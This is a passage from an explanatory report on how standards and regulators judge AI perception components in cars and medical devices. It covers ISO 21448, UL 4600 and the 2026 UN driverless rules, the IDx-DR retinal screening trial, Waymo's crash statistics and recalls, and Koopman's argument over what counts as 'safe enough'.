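Carmakers needed additional standards because the usual one, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. A camera system that fails to recognise a person in a strange costume may have no fault in that sense. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases, in which every part works as designed and the vehicle still does something dangerous. It sorts situations into four groups by whether they are known or unknown, and safe or hazardous. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, change the design or restrict where the car may drive, and then test for hazards they had not thought of. The manufacturer sets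 the acceptable level of remaining risk for the vehicle's behaviour, often from accident statistics.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this thinking to AI components. It covers the component's safety requirements, how datasets are collected and checked, and monitoring after release. Developers must also argue, with evidence, that the component meets its safety requirements. The specification contains no table of permitted error rates.

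UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires such an argument, known as a safety case, for the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists topics the safety case must address but does not prescribe a particular test or technology. It also requires manufacturers to keep measuring whether their assumptions hold on the road. If a safety case assumes a maximum rate at which the car fails to detect pedestrians, the manufacturer has to choose that rate, justify it, and watch for signs that the actual rate is higher.

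The newest rules, adopted by a UN forum on 24 June 2026, are the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They also need an audited safety management system covering the product's whole life, and must prove that their test environments, including simulators, are credible (UN News, 2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the rules took roughly ten years to draft and require a safety case instead of setting a single performance threshold. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, the drafting group's Japanese co-chair told a UN session in March that the rules relied less on strict pass/fail tests than on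 safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service.

Road regulators had approved systems with automated perception before this, though only as part of a complete vehicle. In December 2021 Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which drives the car in motorway traffic jams, under an earlier UN regulation. The original version worked only up to 60 kilometres an hour, combined cameras with radar and a laser scanner, had backup steering and brakes, and required a driver ready to take over. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal government does not approve driving software before it goes on the road but can order a recall afterwards.

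### Why the rules set no error rate for the classifier

The documents differ more in who chooses the numbers than in whether numbers exist:

| Document | Main demand | Who sets numerical targets |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance and proposed rules | Disciplined process; level C at most for now | The developer, to fit the system's safety assessment |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 (draft) | Disciplined process; level C at most in the first issue | The developer, in the component's requirements |
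| FAA roadmap | Evidence agreed case by case, starting with low criticality | The applicant, with the FAA's agreement |
| ISO 21448 | Search for hazardous situations; restrict the domain where needed | The manufacturer, for the vehicle's behaviour |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Disciplined process and a safety argument for the component | The manufacturer, from the vehicle's safety requirements |
| UL 4600 | Safety case for the vehicle | The manufacturer, with a justification |
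| UN rules on automated driving | Safety case, audits and monitoring | The manufacturer, as part of the safety case |

A universal limit on error rates would be hard to set sensibly. The harm from a wrong answer depends on the rest of the vehicle, so a limit that suits a car with three kinds of sensor would be too lenient for a car with one camera. Error rates also depend on the labelling rules and the mix of scenes, so a manufacturer could meet almost any target by choosing easy scenes. If a function had no backup, confirming that it met a safe enough limit would take billions of hours of testing. Aviation had already faced this testing problem with ordinary software, which is one reason its software levels specify the work developers must do instead of failure rates.

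The alternative, a safety case, depends heavily on the people who judge it. An auditor can easily check that a safety case exists, but it is much harder to check that its list of hazards is complete. If the manufacturer and the auditor both overlook a kind of scene, the safety case passes and the gap appears only once the system is in public use. Monitoring in service then limits how long the problem lasts. The National Academies committee concluded that guidance had progressed by the end of 2024, but that safety-critical systems still needed new standards, regulations and testing methods.

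Updates are a further difficulty. The National Academies committee recommends an "outer loop", in which the system detects novel situations and engineers collect data and retrain it. Aviation's rules favour a network that never changes after approval, which makes the evidence easier to trust but leaves gaps unfixed. Robotaxi companies update their software often, which lets them close gaps but weakens the evidence from miles driven with earlier versions.

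### A medical classifier with an approved accuracy

In some medical uses, a regulator can judge a classifier by its accuracy. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first device the agency authorised to make a diagnostic decision of this kind without a doctor interpreting the image. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to repeat the test in a year.

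The company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared its answers with those of a specialist reading centre. They reported that it detected 87.2 percent of cases of more than mild disease (95 percent confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2 percent) and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without such disease. The detection rate exceeded the trial's goal of 85 percent, although the confidence interval extends below that goal.

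A classifier that misses about one case in eight would fail even the most lenient level of IEC 61508, which allows one failure in ten uses. The agency could accept it because the disease usually develops slowly, a missed case can be caught at the next yearly test, and many people with diabetes skip the specialist examination. The authorisation was also narrow, covering one model of camera and adults who had not already been diagnosed with the disease. When the photographs are too poor, the device gives no diagnosis. A few hundred patients are enough to measure an error rate of this size.

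### The crash record of driverless taxis

The largest body of field evidence on learned perception comes from Waymo's robotaxis. Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. By its own analysis, they had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, and 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury. The company compares its crash rate per million miles with human benchmarks for surface streets, and counts every crash regardless of fault.

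The percentages for serious crashes come from very small numbers. For the period to March 2026, which covers 220 million miles, Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, gives the differences from the benchmark as counts. Dividing each count by the matching percentage gives the approximate number of crashes on each side. The intervals below follow from the Waymo counts and treat the human benchmark as exact, so they are somewhat too narrow:

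| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction, with 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | About 48 | About 3 | 94% (82 to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed | About 373 | About 67 | 82% (77 to 86%) |
| Any injury | About 862 | About 155 | 82% (79 to 85%) |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. But because the count is small, the rise from 92 percent in an earlier Waymo update to 94 and then 95 percent is no evidence that the cars were improving.

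Waymo's staff did most of this research. A paper accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* compared 11 types of crash over the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that the paper found 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. The reinsurer Swiss Re separately studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with Waymo and found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. The independent study of about 50 million miles also found a reduction in crashes, of 68 percent.

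The benchmark is harder to defend than the arithmetic. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, objects to comparing a new robotaxi full of safety equipment with an average that includes drunk drivers, very young drivers and 20-year-old cars. A sober, experienced driver in a new car would be a tougher standard. Whether that objection matters depends on which drivers the robotaxis replace. Only a very large correction would erase an 82 percent reduction, but a moderate one could shrink it considerably.

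It is still unclear how the cars' death rate compares with that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would have to drive at least about 270 million miles, without any deaths, to show that they are no more dangerous than human drivers. The death rate on city streets also differs from the national rate, which complicates the comparison.

The record also shows that a car can be acceptable with a failure rate far above one in a billion hours. At an average of 25 miles an hour, three serious crashes in 220 million miles is about one in three million hours, or about 340 times the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure. Other drivers may have caused some of the three. The benchmark for human drivers is about one in 180,000 hours. Waymo's cars compare well because people crash often, and because several sensors, detailed maps and remote assistants make up for the classifiers'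 mistakes, so the crash rates don't measure how often those classifiers are wrong.

### Recalls

Crash totals don't show which kinds of situations cause problems, but recalls reveal some of them. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car, running the same software, made the same mistake and hit the same pickup. Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, and recalled 444 vehicles to update the software.

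Several other recalls involved objects or events that the cars had probably detected but handled badly:

- In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a rival company, struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The software misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.
- In 2024 a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in an alley. The software had assigned the pole a low damage score, as if hitting it would do little harm.
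- In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers.
- In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 because they could drive past stopped school buses.

Koopman also mentions robotaxis that drove into flood water. Few of these failures resemble the mistakes that ImageNet measures, in which a classifier mislabels a clear picture. A utility pole, for example, is a common object, and the error was in what the software inferred about it. Higher accuracy on labelled photographs would probably not have prevented most of these failures. However, a recall requires someone to notice a pattern, so isolated classification errors are less likely to lead to one.

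### The dispute over "safe enough"

Operators argue that being safer than human drivers is enough to justify deploying self-driving cars. On that view, holding back a safer car means more people die, and it makes no sense to demand perfection from machines while tolerating drunk drivers. Waymo estimated in an earlier update that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days, and cited medical professionals who regard such a record as a public health breakthrough.

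Koopman, the principal author of UL 4600, agrees that driverless cars should be no worse than human drivers on average, but calls this "table stakes", meaning a minimum requirement. He imagines that every American car becomes autonomous tomorrow and yearly road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on crosswalks near schools, hit by speeding robotaxis that ran red lights. Hardly anyone would accept this, despite the much lower death toll. He concludes that regulators also have to look for "risk hot spots", where harm is concentrated in one kind of situation or on one group of people.

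He would replace the single average with several conditions, and a car that failed one could not make up for it by doing very well on another. Besides matching human drivers overall, the car should be as good at avoiding crashes as a competent professional driver, follow the rules of the road unless it has a good reason not to, and avoid shifting risk onto any identifiable group. It should also have no defects that would justify a recall.

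The extreme case shows that an average can't be the whole standard, but it doesn't show that any real fleet has such a problem. Waymo's record is reassuring on whether its cars protect their passengers at the expense of people outside. The company reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 84 percent fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. If the cars were favoring their passengers in this way, those reductions should be smaller than the overall reduction, and they are not.

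School buses are a better example for Koopman's argument. A robotaxi that passes a stopped bus when no child is crossing adds nothing to the crash statistics, so it could do this many times before anyone was hurt, and its average would look excellent until then. The same is true of cars that block fire engines. Operators can reply that they fix such faults once they know of them, as the recalls show, but this also supports Koopman, because the average did not reveal the faults.

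Recalls have the opposite weakness. They work for a defect someone can describe, such as a camera that turns on too slowly, but not for a car that crashes more often than others for no identifiable reason. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads could become more dangerous even though there might be no particular fault to correct. A rule that requires only the absence of unreasonable risk could allow such cars if regulators interpreted it as narrowly as recall law. Comparing crash rates would identify them, provided the fleet had driven far enough.

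The UN rules allow both kinds of evidence, since a safety case can include crash statistics and an analysis of particular hazards. How strict the rules are in practice will depend on what national authorities accept. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but cautioned against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".
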